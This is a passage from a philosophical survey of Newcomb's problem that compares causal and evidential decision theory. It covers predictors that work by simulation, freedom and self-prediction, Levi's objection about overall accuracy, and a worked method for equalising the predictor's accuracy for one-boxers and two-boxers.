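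Viger and colleagues try to repair that part by treating a decision as a process that begins at the examination and ends when the contestant takes the boxes. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through can't affect the ball, which has already left the club, but a golfer with an injured shoulder who plans to stop swinging at contact will hit bad shots, because the two halves of a swing are not independent. They argue that a rational person's states of mind must similarly cohere over time, and that her final choice belongs with the states the predictor observed. They agree that a friend who replaces a sick contestant at the last minute, without ever having been examined by the predictor, should take both boxes.

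Neal replies to both accounts that, as a matter of common sense, people can reconsider a view they already hold and reach a quite different one. The history of the problem supports him. Spohn reports that he was an ardent two-boxer from 1976 until a few years before his paper, and that Richard Jeffrey changed his mind several times. A predictor who examined Spohn in 1980 would have found no latent commitment to one-boxing. The belief about polar bears is a poor comparison because hardly anyone who thinks about polar bears in Africa changes their mind.

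The golf analogy has a similar problem. The injured golfer is already planning to cut her swing short before she hits the ball, and the plan spoils the part of the swing before contact. If a loud noise made her stop just after contact, the shot would be no worse. A participant who changes her mind after the filling resembles the startled golfer. Changes of mind that the predictor fails to foresee may be rare, but that doesn't give them any influence over the box.

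Viger and colleagues also deny the claim two-boxers rely on most, that someone who one-boxed and won $1,000,000 would have won $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. They argue that if she had chosen differently, either the prediction would have been different too, or the predictor would have been wrong, contrary to its stipulated success rate. But a predictor with a 99 percent success rate is sometimes wrong, so supposing that a particular forecast had failed doesn't contradict the rate.

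In another comparison from Viger and colleagues, the opaque box certainly holds the million, but lifting the lid of the other box will, 99 times out of 100, open a trapdoor through which the million disappears. Few people would take the $1,000. Viger and colleagues suspect that this would still be true if the mechanism had been set in advance on the basis of a prediction, and they think Newcomb's problem is closer to this case than two-boxers admit. CDT can explain why the cases differ. In Newcomb's problem, the participant's choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, whereas taking the $1,000 when the trap is set destroys a million that she would otherwise have taken home. Two-boxing therefore no longer dominates in the trapdoor case, and CDT favours leaving the $1,000 whenever the probability that the trap is set exceeds 0.001.

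Much of what Viger and colleagues say is compatible with two-boxing. The kind of person whom the predictor expects to one-box gets more money, and a causal decision theorist would try to become that kind of person if she had the chance before the predictor examined her. Viger and colleagues concede that once the participant stands before the boxes, she can no longer influence the predictor. Their remaining reason for taking one box is that her choice will result from a process whose signs the predictor has already read. They say they are not defending an evidence-based theory, but it is hard to see how those signs could matter to her at that point except as evidence.

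### Why the contents must be unknown

CDT recommends two-boxing only if the participant's choice has no appreciable effect on the chance that the box is full. EDT recommends one-boxing only if her choice is strong enough evidence about whether the box is full. Her probability that it is full must be more than 0.001 higher given that she one-boxes than given that she two-boxes. With an accuracy of 0.9, the difference is 0.8. If she can see the contents, the difference is zero.

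If both boxes are transparent, two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever the player sees, so EDT and CDT both recommend it. Neal notes that some writers, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, would still take only one box. They instead defend functional decision theory, which recommends choosing the best output for the decision procedure one is using.

Letting her look also causes trouble for the predictor. She now has four possible strategies, which Viger and colleagues set out, because she can make her choice depend on what she sees:

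| Strategy | If the predictor fills the box | If the predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Wins $1,000,000; forecast right | Wins $0; forecast wrong |
| Always take both | Wins $1,001,000; forecast wrong | Wins $1,000; forecast right |
| Take one if full, both if empty | Wins $1,000,000; forecast right | Wins $1,000; forecast right |
| Take both if full, one if empty | Wins $1,001,000; forecast wrong | Wins $0; forecast wrong |

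The predictor is bound to be right about participants who use the third strategy and wrong about those who use the fourth, so it can't be 99 percent accurate for every kind of participant. As Neal points out, the direction of influence has also changed, because the forecast now affects the choice.

She can also learn the contents without seeing them. In the game-show story by Viger and colleagues, the oracle asked the philosophy student only about her studies, and she knows from her friends' scorn for the one-boxer how philosophy students choose. Neal observes that she can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then adds almost nothing to what she knows, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The $1,000 that the story mocks her for leaving with was the most she could have got.

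### When the predictor simulates the participant

Predicting the choice by simulating the participant threatens the condition that the boxes are filled before the choice is made. Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail to reach an accuracy of, say, 0.9999. Some people's choices will depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface, or on whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation, and statistics about similar people won't capture that.

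The predictor would measure the participant's brain and body during the examination and then run a simulation of her deliberating in a copy of the room, faster than real time. If the simulated participant took one box, the predictor would put the million in the real box. Lewis had already described a predictor that makes a replica of you and watches what the replica does. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described this without asking how you would know that you weren't the replica.

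Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how a system's states work together and not of what the system is made of. On that view a sufficiently detailed simulation of the participant is conscious and has the same thoughts as she does. Someone deliberating about the boxes therefore can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. If she is real, the box has already been filled, and one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, the real box is still waiting for her decision, and one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. With even odds, the CDT advantage of one-boxing is

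½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in this sum, because each effect is the same whatever the other version of her does. EDT also favours one-boxing, by $999,000 × R, which is nearly twice as much when R is close to 1, because EDT also counts what her choice indicates about the other version's choice.

The argument works with less than even odds. If her probability of being the simulation is s, CDT favours one-boxing whenever s × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $1,000, which is true for any s above 1 in 1,001. A participant who merely suspects that functionalism is correct and that the predictor works by simulation may already assign a probability above that threshold.

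The advice changes slightly if the predictor runs several simulations. Neal considers a predictor that runs three and goes with the majority. If the real and simulated participants all choose at random with the same probability of one-boxing, the best probability is about 0.99983, which raises the expected winnings by eight cents compared with always taking one box.

One way to resist the main argument is to reject functionalism. Someone who thinks that a simulation would have no experiences can be sure that she is not one, since she is having experiences. Neal accepts that such a person should treat the case like prediction from statistics, where he recommends taking both boxes.

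The argument also assumes that the simulated participant cares how much money the real one gets. The simulation will probably cease to exist soon after choosing and will never spend any money. If it cared only about itself, its choice would not matter to it, and the deliberating participant should choose as though she were real. EDT would again recommend one box and CDT two. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared nothing for a near-perfect likeness would have no reason to care about her own future self. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his own condition that participants have no concern for what any other participant receives. To keep both, he has to count the real participant's winnings as the simulation's own.

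A third response is that this isn't Newcomb's problem, because the participant is supposed to know that the box was filled before she began to deliberate, and here she doesn't. Neal acknowledges the force of this objection and says that, on this view, a Newcomb problem with very high accuracy is impossible. Even if the case does count as Newcomb's problem, it can't decide between the theories, because they recommend the same choice in it.

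Neal also concludes that the strong appeal of one-boxing when the predictor is almost perfect does not support EDT, because CDT would recommend one box too in any such case. This conclusion is less secure. He himself says that many people find one-boxing right at an accuracy of 90 percent, which he thinks a predictor might reach without simulating anyone, so their view needs some other explanation.

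It is doubtful that anyone could simulate a human being this closely. Quantum physics doesn't allow an exact copy of a person's physical state without disturbing the original, and Neal suspects that for some people even slight errors would change the outcome. Digital computers, by contrast, are designed so that their states can be copied. If the participant were an artificial intelligence in an artificial environment, a predictor could run a duplicate of it on a faster machine and forecast its choice perfectly. Neal sets this case aside because the standard problem is about how humans should choose, and he isn't sure the right choice for a program would be the same. One would first have to settle whether the program and its duplicate were two conscious beings or one.

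## Leaving the choice free during deliberation

The setup requires that the participant still be free to change her mind once the boxes are full. This condition is included because one may wonder whether a program has anything left to decide if a predictor can find out what it will do by running a copy of it, and people have the same doubt about themselves. Neal's version of the condition uses "free" in its ordinary sense, which doesn't imply that the choice is undetermined.

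For the participant to be free in the ordinary sense, her act must follow from her decision, and her decision must depend on her reasoning. Joyce calls the first condition Efficacy in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), and expresses it by giving an act probability 1 on the supposition that she decides to do it. Efficacy would fail if the host strapped down one of her arms so that she could reach only the opaque box. The second condition would fail if a hypnotist had made sure she would decide to take both boxes however she reasoned.

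EDT and CDT both need this condition, because each is a rule for picking the best of several available acts. When only one act is available, both rules pick it. It may still be true that taking both boxes would have paid the strapped participant $1,000 more, but she can't act on that.

### The objection that a predictable choice is not free

Mackie thought it "idle" to ask what one should do in a Newcomb situation if one's earlier character determines the choice. Neal reports that Mackie softened this view for cases where character and choice are linked loosely enough for the predictor to make mistakes. In 1974, George Schlesinger had started from the opposite premise, that voluntary choices are inherently unpredictable, and concluded that one should take both boxes.

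John Pollock reached a view like Mackie's in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010). He first supposes that the predictor bases the prediction on a gene with two variants, which incline people towards one box or two as long as they haven't solved the problem. Anyone who has solved it will take both boxes whichever variant she carries, and will receive $501,000 on average if the variants are equally common. Neal, who quotes and discusses the argument, objects that this isn't Newcomb's problem, since these careful two-boxers have no reason to expect an empty box. Pollock then considers a more complex property that also predicts the choices of careful people. He says that such a property determines their choices entirely, so they are not choosing voluntarily even if it seems to them that they are. He still thinks that taking both boxes would be right for anyone who really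 had a choice.

Neal replies that if the property makes these choices involuntary, it does so whether or not a predictor uses it. That seems right, and it means the difficulty has little to do with Newcomb's problem. Suppose someone fills the opaque box by tossing a coin instead of relying on a prediction. The participant still has the same property, so anyone who thinks she had no choice when there was a predictor should think she has none now. On that view, decision theory could not guide any of her decisions.

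In online discussions, the objection often takes the form of a dilemma. If the participant is free, she can do the opposite of what the predictor expected, so she should take both boxes. If she isn't free, she has no decision to make and can only hope she is the sort of person who takes only one.

A free participant can do the opposite of what the predictor expected, but it doesn't follow that she is likely to. Reuben Stern defends a more careful version of this idea in the 2018 collection, which Gallow describes. Stern thinks that, to the extent that the norms of rational choice apply to her, a participant should regard herself as unpredictable, and so as one of the few exceptions to the predictor's accuracy. If she believes this, she no longer thinks her choice is evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Gallow accepts that much but denies that the dispute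 between EDT and CDT is therefore about the nature of choice. CDT recommends taking both boxes whether or not the predictor can foresee her choice, so only EDT's recommendation depends on whether her choice is predictable.

The blogger thiagovscoelho argues that nobody could rationally believe that she is in Newcomb's problem. Before she chooses, her confidence that the forecast will match her act has to rest on some mechanism that connects the causes of the forecast with the causes of the act. If the mechanism bypasses her deliberation, she has no rational choice to make. If her deliberation can still affect her act, then once she takes this into account, she can't know that the forecast will match.

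The last step assumes that a predictor could foresee everything about her except how she will deliberate. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is 80% accurate, perhaps from using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The two groups differ in many ways, some of which may affect how hard people are willing to think about a decision, how well they reason, or what examples of deliberation they have come across. Such differences influence the choice through deliberation, and the predictor can use them without interfering with anyone's thoughts.

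### Predictability without compulsion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines determinism as the thesis that earlier conditions and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. Incompatibilists believe that if determinism is true, we have no free will, while compatibilists believe that we might have it anyway. *Luck Swallows Everything* describes the compatibilist view that you are free, whatever determined your character, as long as nobody is holding a gun to your head and you are not drugged, in chains or acting under a post-hypnotic command.

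On this view, a forecast does not threaten freedom. If a shop gives you too much change, a friend may predict with near certainty that you will hand it back. You hand it back because you think you should, and your friend's correct prediction doesn't push you into it. Joyce's 2018 conditions take this compatibilist view further by tying each act to an earlier brain state while still requiring the participant to be free. Neal credits Joyce with explaining how an act can be both tied to that state and free. The state can lead to the act through the participant's own weighing of the arguments, and it then constrains her no more than her education does.

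An incompatibilist can accept Newcomb's problem too, as long as she believes people are in fact free. The predictor needs only statistical regularities, and weak ones are enough. At an accuracy of 0.51, EDT already favours one-boxing by $19,000. Hardly anyone would say that a person isn't free because others can predict her choice 51 percent of the time.

Some people online propose a stricter test, under which an act is unfree if somebody can predict it better than chance however hard the agent tries to be unpredictable. The predictor's record doesn't show that participants' choices are unfree by this test, because participants are trying to win money, and a predictor that does well with them may do badly with people who are trying to be unpredictable.

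Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the possibility that the act of an agent who is free to choose between her options can't always be predicted, even with full information about her and her situation and even if she doesn't decide by chance. This might happen with an agent who learns the forecast and is determined to defy it, since any forecast she learns will be wrong. The participant in Newcomb's problem doesn't learn the forecast, however, and a predictor that can't always be right could still usually be right.

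From the participant's point of view, the acts are open because she doesn't yet know which one she will do. *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will* describes the agents in Sobel's cases as sure, or nearly sure, that someone has already predicted what they will do, but not sure which act that is until they act. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) traces a similar idea through several philosophers, who attribute our sense of freedom to a gap between evidence and decision. When someone wonders whether to go to bed or stay up reading, for example, nothing she believes compels her to decide either way. She could have this kind of freedom even in a deterministic world.

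*Prediction and Decision* (2026) holds that a decision, like a prediction, gives you a view of your own future, but one based on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. It argues that the two remain distinct even for a volunteer in a psychology experiment who receives a brain implant that lets neuroscientists control her thoughts, and who is assured that they won't make her do anything out of character. This arrangement is far more intrusive than the one in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor only observes the chooser.

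Determinism raises a separate problem for CDT. If the past and the laws of nature settle what you will do, the laws are in some ways like a predictor that never fails, and every choice you make resembles a Newcomb problem. Adam Elga has used this resemblance to challenge CDT with a formal proof, and Fusco (2023) defends CDT. They disagree about whether CDT gives good advice to free agents in such a world, so both assume that these agents have a choice to make.

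### A predictor that is never wrong

With R = 1, two of the four outcomes disappear:

| | Forecast of one-boxing (opaque box full) | Forecast of two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | never occurs |
| Two-boxing | never occurs | $1,000 |

This seems to count against dominance, which compares the two acts column by column, because one outcome in each column now never occurs. Among the outcomes that do occur, the participant seems to be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

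Terence Horgan, whose essays thiagovscoelho discusses, wrote two opposed arguments about this case. Both rest on the principle that one should consider only outcomes within one's power. The argument for two-boxing starts from the contents of the box. If it is full, the participant has the power to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. If it is empty, she has the power to get $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking one. Either way, the best outcome within her power comes from taking both. The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's perfection. The participant knows that the forecast will be right, and she knows this without assuming anything about which act she will choose. So she lacks the power to make the forecast wrong, and the only outcomes within her power are getting $1,000,000 by taking one box and getting $1,000 by taking both.

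Horgan favoured one-boxing, but he could not show that it was the only rational approach. He concluded that the problem is a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two genuine principles of rationality conflict.

Knowing that the forecast will not be wrong is different from being unable to make it wrong, and the argument for one-boxing depends on inferring the inability from the knowledge. Suppose that the million is in the box and nobody can remove it. If the participant is unable to make the forecast wrong, she can't take both boxes, so something must be stopping her. Fixed contents, a forecast that could not be wrong and a free choice between the two acts are therefore inconsistent. Someone who insists on a predictor that could not be wrong has to give up either the fixed contents, as believers in backward causation do, or the free choice, and Newcomb's problem requires both.

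*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* defines an infallible predictor in a weaker sense, as one that is certainly *actually* correct. Such a predictor makes no mistakes, although it would have made one if the participant had chosen differently. She can then choose freely, and dominance reasoning still applies, because it compares what each act would bring, whether or not anyone does it. We often rely on such comparisons, as when we never touch a hot stove because we would get burned if we did.

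A follower of EDT won't find this persuasive. She can grant that someone who took both boxes would get $1,001,000 if the opaque box were full, but she is certain to get only $1,000 if she takes both. EDT and CDT disagree in the same way at lower accuracies. When R rises from 0.999 to 1, EDT's value for one-boxing goes from $999,000 to $1,000,000 and its value for two-boxing from $2,000 to $1,000. Under CDT, two-boxing stays ahead by $1,000. Neither theory treats a perfect predictor as a special case, and *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to feel otherwise, and that this common feeling comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion.

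Even if the predictor is right with probability 1, all four outcomes may still be possible. Isaac Levi distinguishes probability 1 from absolute certainty in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). If one tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will approach one half with probability 1, but it could still fail to do so. Similarly, a participant could give the two outcomes in which the predictor is wrong a probability of zero without ruling them out.

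Most authors avoid the case of a perfect predictor. Nozick (1969) asked only for near-certainty, and Newcomb did not insist on perfection, according to a paper by Wolpert and Benford that Neal cites. Neal excludes perfect accuracy (R = 1) because he doesn't see how it could happen in the real world, or how a participant could be absolutely certain of it if it did. Even a long record of correct predictions doesn't justify that certainty. The narrator in Leslie (1991) has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could, and has always found a message from a "Professor Laplace" who foresaw what he did. Under the mathematician Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another success after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The narrator should therefore still allow a 1 in 20,002 chance that the next forecast will be wrong.

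### When the participant is certain of her own choice

A different probability causes trouble when it reaches 1, namely the participant's own probability that she will do a particular act. The usual definition of a conditional probability is a ratio:

Pr(S | A) = Pr(S and A) / Pr(A)

Suppose that R is 0.9 and the participant thinks there is one chance in a thousand that she will take both boxes. The probability that she takes both and finds the opaque box full is 0.0001, and dividing by 0.001 gives 0.1, which is 1 − R. Any other positive probability of two-boxing would give the same answer. But if she is certain that she will take one box, the ratio is zero divided by zero. EDT's formula then assigns no value to two-boxing, so she can't compare it with one-boxing. CDT's formula avoids this problem because it uses Pr(S) instead of Pr(S | A).

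One remedy is to require that the participant not be certain of her choice until she has made it. Another is to drop the definition of conditional probability and treat it as basic. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, list several philosophers who do this, beginning with Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Ramsey thought that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without any definite degree of belief in p. This suits Newcomb's problem well, because the participant can judge from the predictor's record alone that the opaque box is 90 percent likely to be empty if she takes both boxes. She needs no opinion about how likely she is to take both.

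Pruss (2025) finds another difficulty with knowing too much about oneself. If you discover that you are firmly committed to a principle that recommends one-boxing, you can infer that the opaque box is full. But if you know what the predictor did, you should take both boxes, so it is irrational to follow the principle once you know you are committed to it. A principle that recommends two-boxing doesn't have this problem, because if you discover that you are committed to it, you can infer that the opaque box is empty, and taking both is still best.

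The freedom to reconsider weakens this argument somewhat. She is no longer choosing if the commitment is so firm that nothing could change her mind. If she could still change it, the discovery is weaker evidence of what she will do. It may still be strong evidence of what the predictor forecast, in which case she should no longer use the predictor's general accuracy.

### Levi and Joyce on predicting one's own act

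Levi thinks that while you are deciding between some acts, you should not assign any probability to your doing one of them, even one short of certainty. In his phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Wolfgang Spohn had argued for much the same view in 1977.

Levi's argument about bets can be restated for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the participant prefers two-boxing, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she takes both boxes. She can make sure of winning by taking both, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $100. If the price she would pay measures her degree of belief, she is certain that she will take both boxes. But Levi also holds that an act is an option for you only if you regard it as a serious possibility. One-boxing is then no longer an option for her, and she has no alternatives left to choose between. The same would happen in every decision. Levi calls this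 "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and he avoids it by not allowing agents to assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing between.

Liu and Price use Ramsey's theory, which defines degrees of belief by the gambles a person would accept, to explain why bets on your own acts don't measure belief. Such a bet is just a prize for doing the act. If someone offers a follower of CDT a bet that costs $1 and pays $5,000 if she one-boxes, she will buy it and take one box. This shows that she prefers $5,000 to the $1,000 in the transparent box, but not how likely she thought she was to one-box before the offer.

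Levi concedes that assigning probabilities to one's own options needn't be incoherent, but he thinks such probabilities are useless. He is replying to Włodek Rabinowicz, who concludes from the failure of the bets that probabilities are less closely tied to betting than Levi supposes. Joyce agrees, since our inability to measure a belief with wagers shows only that the belief is difficult to measure.

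Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He describes the predictor's skill as a high probability that the participant will do what the predictor forecast, given the forecast. EDT needs the probability of the forecast given the act, and one can't get from the one to the other without saying how probable each forecast is. Once one has said that, the probability calculus also fixes how probable each act is. The link is easy to see in numbers. If q is the participant's probability that she will one-box, her probability that the box is full is

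p = q × R + (1 − q) × (1 − R)

If R is 0.9, a participant who sets p at 0.3 is committed to setting q at 0.25, which means she has predicted her own choice, whether or not she meant to.

The standard setup avoids most of this difficulty because it gives the predictor's accuracy conditional on the act, which EDT can use directly. CDT needs p to calculate the value of each act, but not to compare the acts. The two theories therefore disagree even about a participant who has no opinion on what she will do. Levi accepts theories that use only the probabilities of outcomes given acts. In Newcomb's problem, such a theory gives the same values as EDT.

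Joyce makes a similar point about CDT, which he says doesn't force anyone to predict her own acts. But he thinks Levi has it backwards, and that beliefs about what one will do are essential to deliberation. He agrees that it would be absurd to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it", and CDT rules that out by leaving an act's probability out of the calculation of its value. As the participant thinks about her options, her confidence that she will decide on one of them rises and falls with how good it looks, and when she becomes certain, she has decided. In most matters this would be wishful thinking, but here the belief makes itself true, so whatever degree of confidence she adopts is evidence in its own favour.

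In Newcomb's problem, a participant who is moved by the dominance argument becomes steadily less confident that the opaque box is full as she deliberates. If she begins undecided, with q at 0.5, she thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty. By the time she is certain that she will take both boxes, her probability that it is full has fallen to 0.1. CDT gives her no reason to reconsider, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at every stage.

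Joyce uses the same idea against Richard Jeffrey, who came to think late in life that Newcomb problems are not really decisions. Jeffrey thought that people who face them know too much about how their acts correlate with the state of the world to see their choices as free. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce replies that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts. A free agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, a claim he calls the evidential autonomy thesis. But the thesis must not extend to the connection between act and forecast. A participant who also ignored that connection would not treat her choice as evidence about what is in the box, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

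Alan Hájek opposes Levi even more firmly. Vavova reports that he thinks prediction belongs in deliberation. Liu and Price regard the quarrel between Levi and Joyce as largely verbal. Both sides agree that while you are deciding, you settle what you will do rather than find it out from evidence. Joyce counts the resulting state of mind as a special kind of belief, whereas Ramsey would count it as an intention and allow a belief only afterwards. Liu and Price's diagnosis seems fair, but it doesn't answer Levi's complaint about Newcomb's problem, which has to be met with the point about conditional accuracy.

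Joyce and Ramsey also agree that only the choice you are making now has the special status. You can predict your later choices as you would predict someone else's. CDT's advice to bind yourself before the examination relies on predicting that you would take both boxes without the contract.

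## Making the predictor equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers

To apply EDT, a participant needs two figures from the predictor's record. R1 is the probability that the forecast is right given that she takes one box, and R2 is the probability that it is right given that she takes both. Statements of the problem usually give a single figure, such as "99 percent accurate". She can apply EDT if this means that R1 and R2 are both 0.99, but not if it means only that 99 percent of all forecasts are right, because the overall rate doesn't determine R1 and R2.

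*Newcomb's many problems* (Levi 1978, first published in 1975) took the story to be about the predictor's overall accuracy. As Neal explains the objection, high overall accuracy doesn't ensure that R1 and R2 are both high if one choice is much more common than the other. Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution.

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 participants take both boxes, and that the predictor forecasts two-boxing every time without examining anybody. Its overall accuracy is 99 percent, but it is right about every two-boxer and wrong about all ten one-boxers, so R1 = 0 and R2 = 1. Because the opaque box is always empty, EDT values one-boxing at $0 and two-boxing at $1,000, so it recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

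A predictor that always forecasts one-boxing can be right most of the time without creating the paradox. It fills the opaque box for everybody, so two-boxers get $1,001,000, one-boxers get $1,000,000, and both theories recommend taking both boxes. Slate is right that the predictor needn't be very accurate "to make the paradox work", but overlooks this problem when it offers such a predictor as proof. Of the first 148 letters that readers sent to Gardner's column to resolve the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, and Slate points out that with such a crowd anyone could be right more than 70 percent of the time by always forecasting one-boxing.

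### When each kind of forecast is reliable

One might try to fix this by requiring that forecasts of one-boxing and forecasts of two-boxing both usually come true. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 100 people and two-boxing for 900, and is right 90 percent of the time in each group:

| | Forecast of one-boxing | Forecast of two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 90 | 90 | 180 |
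| Took both boxes | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 one-boxers found the opaque box full, so R1 is 0.5. Of the 820 two-boxers, 810 found it empty, so R2 is about 0.988. The predictor was no more accurate for one-boxers than a coin toss, although 90% of its one-boxing predictions and 90% of its two-boxing predictions were correct.

EDT still favours one-boxing here, by $500,000 to about $13,200. That depends on how often the predictor makes each forecast, however. If 90 percent of each kind of forecast is right, the figures come out as follows:

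| Share of forecasts that are for one-boxing | R1 | R2 | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.988 | $500,000 | $13,195 |
| 1% | 0.083 | 0.999 | $83,333 | $2,121 |
| 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.99999 | $899 | $1,011 |

EDT switches to recommending two-boxing when the predictor forecasts one-boxing for fewer than about one participant in 8,900, as in the bottom row. Levi later described the predictor's skill as a high probability of each act given that it was forecast. Because of this threshold, his description doesn't determine what EDT recommends unless we also know how common each forecast is.

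Doctors have the same problem with diagnostic tests. If one person in a hundred has a disease, a test that declares everybody healthy is right 99 percent of the time but useless. So doctors measure the share of ill people the test detects and the share of healthy people it clears. R1 and R2 are the corresponding figures for a predictor. Neal answers Levi by including them in the problem's setup, because they measure the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each way. He notes that Bermúdez makes a similar comment on Mackie.

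### The rule for unequal accuracies

If R1 and R2 differ, the two EDT values are

V(one-boxing) = R1 × $1,000,000

V(two-boxing) = $1,000 + (1 − R2) × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher value when

R1 × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R2) × 1,000,000

Dividing by a million and collecting the accuracies on the left gives R1 + R2 > 1.001, or

(R1 + R2) / 2 > 0.5005

The equal-accuracy threshold thus applies to the average of the two accuracies, R1 and R2, which weights them equally even if hardly anyone one-boxes. Overall accuracy weights them by how many people make each choice. If b is the base rate, the share of participants who one-box, overall accuracy is b × R1 + (1 − b) × R2, so R1 hardly affects it when b is 0.01.

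An average of one half means that the predictor has no skill. Suppose it ignores the participant and forecasts one-boxing with some fixed probability p. Then R1 is p and R2 is 1 − p, so their average is one half whatever p is. For example, p is zero for a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing. EDT favours one-boxing once the average is very slightly above one half.

With R1 = 0.2 and R2 = 0.9, the rule gives a result that may seem odd. The average is 0.55, so EDT should recommend one box, and it does:

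V(one-boxing) = 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000

V(two-boxing) = $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $101,000

Four out of five one-boxers get nothing, but one-boxers find the million twice as often as two-boxers do. EDT compares those two frequencies, so it still recommends one-boxing. I suspect few people would feel much inclined to one-box in this case, which may be a reason to avoid such figures when presenting the problem.

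The rule also shows when Levi's objection applies. Suppose that 11 of 1,000 participants one-box and that the predictor is wrong about 10 of the 1,000. Even if all ten mistakes are about one-boxers, the predictor is right about the eleventh, so R1 is 1/11, and EDT values one-boxing at $90,909 and two-boxing at $1,000. With only ten one-boxers, the predictor could be wrong about all of them. High overall accuracy therefore fails to produce a conflict only when one of the choices is about as rare as the predictor's mistakes.

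R1 and R2 count equally only if utility is linear in money. For any utility function u, with M for $1,000,000 and K for $1,000, EDT favours one-boxing when

R1 × [u(M) − u(0)] + R2 × [u(M + K) − u(K)] > u(M + K) − u(0)

The participant who needs exactly $1,000 for medical treatment has utilities of 0, 0.9, 1 and 1.001 for the four outcomes. Under EDT, she should one-box when R1 + 0.101 × R2 > 1.001, so R1 matters about ten times as much as R2. Even if the predictor never misjudges a two-boxer, R1 must be above 0.9, because she would go without treatment if she one-boxed and the box was empty. If the predictor never misjudges a one-boxer, an R2 of 0.01 is enough.

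Equal accuracy is therefore a simplification. Neal adopts it as one, and Joyce does without it. It is useful in practice because, if R1 and R2 both equal R, overall accuracy is also R whatever the base rate, so a single figure is no longer ambiguous. It also makes the predictor's being right probabilistically independent of the act. Nozick marked this independence as an assumption, with a bracketed "let us assume", when he set out the expected-utility argument in Gardner's column. The problem still requires a figure for the accuracy given each act.

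### Equalising the accuracies

A real predictor would probably not be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers unless somebody designed it to be. Neal shows how to equalize the accuracy of a predictor that sorts people into categories and knows how often the members of each category one-box.

In his main example, a large group makes up 80 percent of the population and a small group the other 20 percent. Five percent of the large group would take one box, and 55 percent of the small group would. Among 1,000 participants, that comes to:

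| | Would take one box | Would take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Large group (800) | 40 | 760 |
| Small group (200) | 110 | 90 |
| Total | 150 | 850 |

The obvious method is to predict that each person will do what most of their group does, which means two-boxing for the large group and one-boxing for the small one. The predictor then correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers and 760 of the 850 two-boxers, so its accuracy is 0.733 for one-boxers (R1) and 0.894 for two-boxers (R2).

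To even these out, the predictor has to catch more one-boxers at the expense of some two-boxers. It goes on forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the small group, and it also forecasts one-boxing for a randomly chosen 13.9 percent of the large group. About 5.5 of the large group's 40 one-boxers now get a correct forecast, while about 105 of its 760 two-boxers get a wrong one. The accuracies become

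R1 = (110 + 0.139 × 40) / 150 = 0.770

R2 = (0.861 × 760) / 850 = 0.770

and Neal finds that no other pair of forecasting probabilities gives a higher equal accuracy for these groups.

Randomising lowers the predictor's overall accuracy from 87 percent to 77 percent, and EDT's margin in favour of one-boxing from about $626,000 to about $540,000. A predictor trying to be right as often as possible would never randomise like this, so a participant who believes that R1 and R2 are exactly equal has to believe that the predictor is aiming for equality.

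For any number of categories, let wᵢ be the share of the population in category i, qᵢ the share of that category who would one-box, and pᵢ the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for its members. Then

R1 = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

R2 = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

The denominator of R1 counts all the one-boxers, and the numerator counts those the predictor expects to one-box. The formula for R2 does the same for two-boxers. The predictor knows the w's and q's and looks for p's that make R1 and R2 equal. With two categories, at most one pair of p's normally gives a chosen accuracy, but with three or more, the predictor can usually choose from a range of p's.

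In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40 percent one-box, and everyone else two-boxes. Most people in both groups take both boxes, so the obvious method forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 96 percent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer, so R1 is zero, as in Levi's objection. To equalise the accuracies, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 94.1 percent of the mixed group, even though most of that group will two-box. R1 and R2 are then both 0.941.

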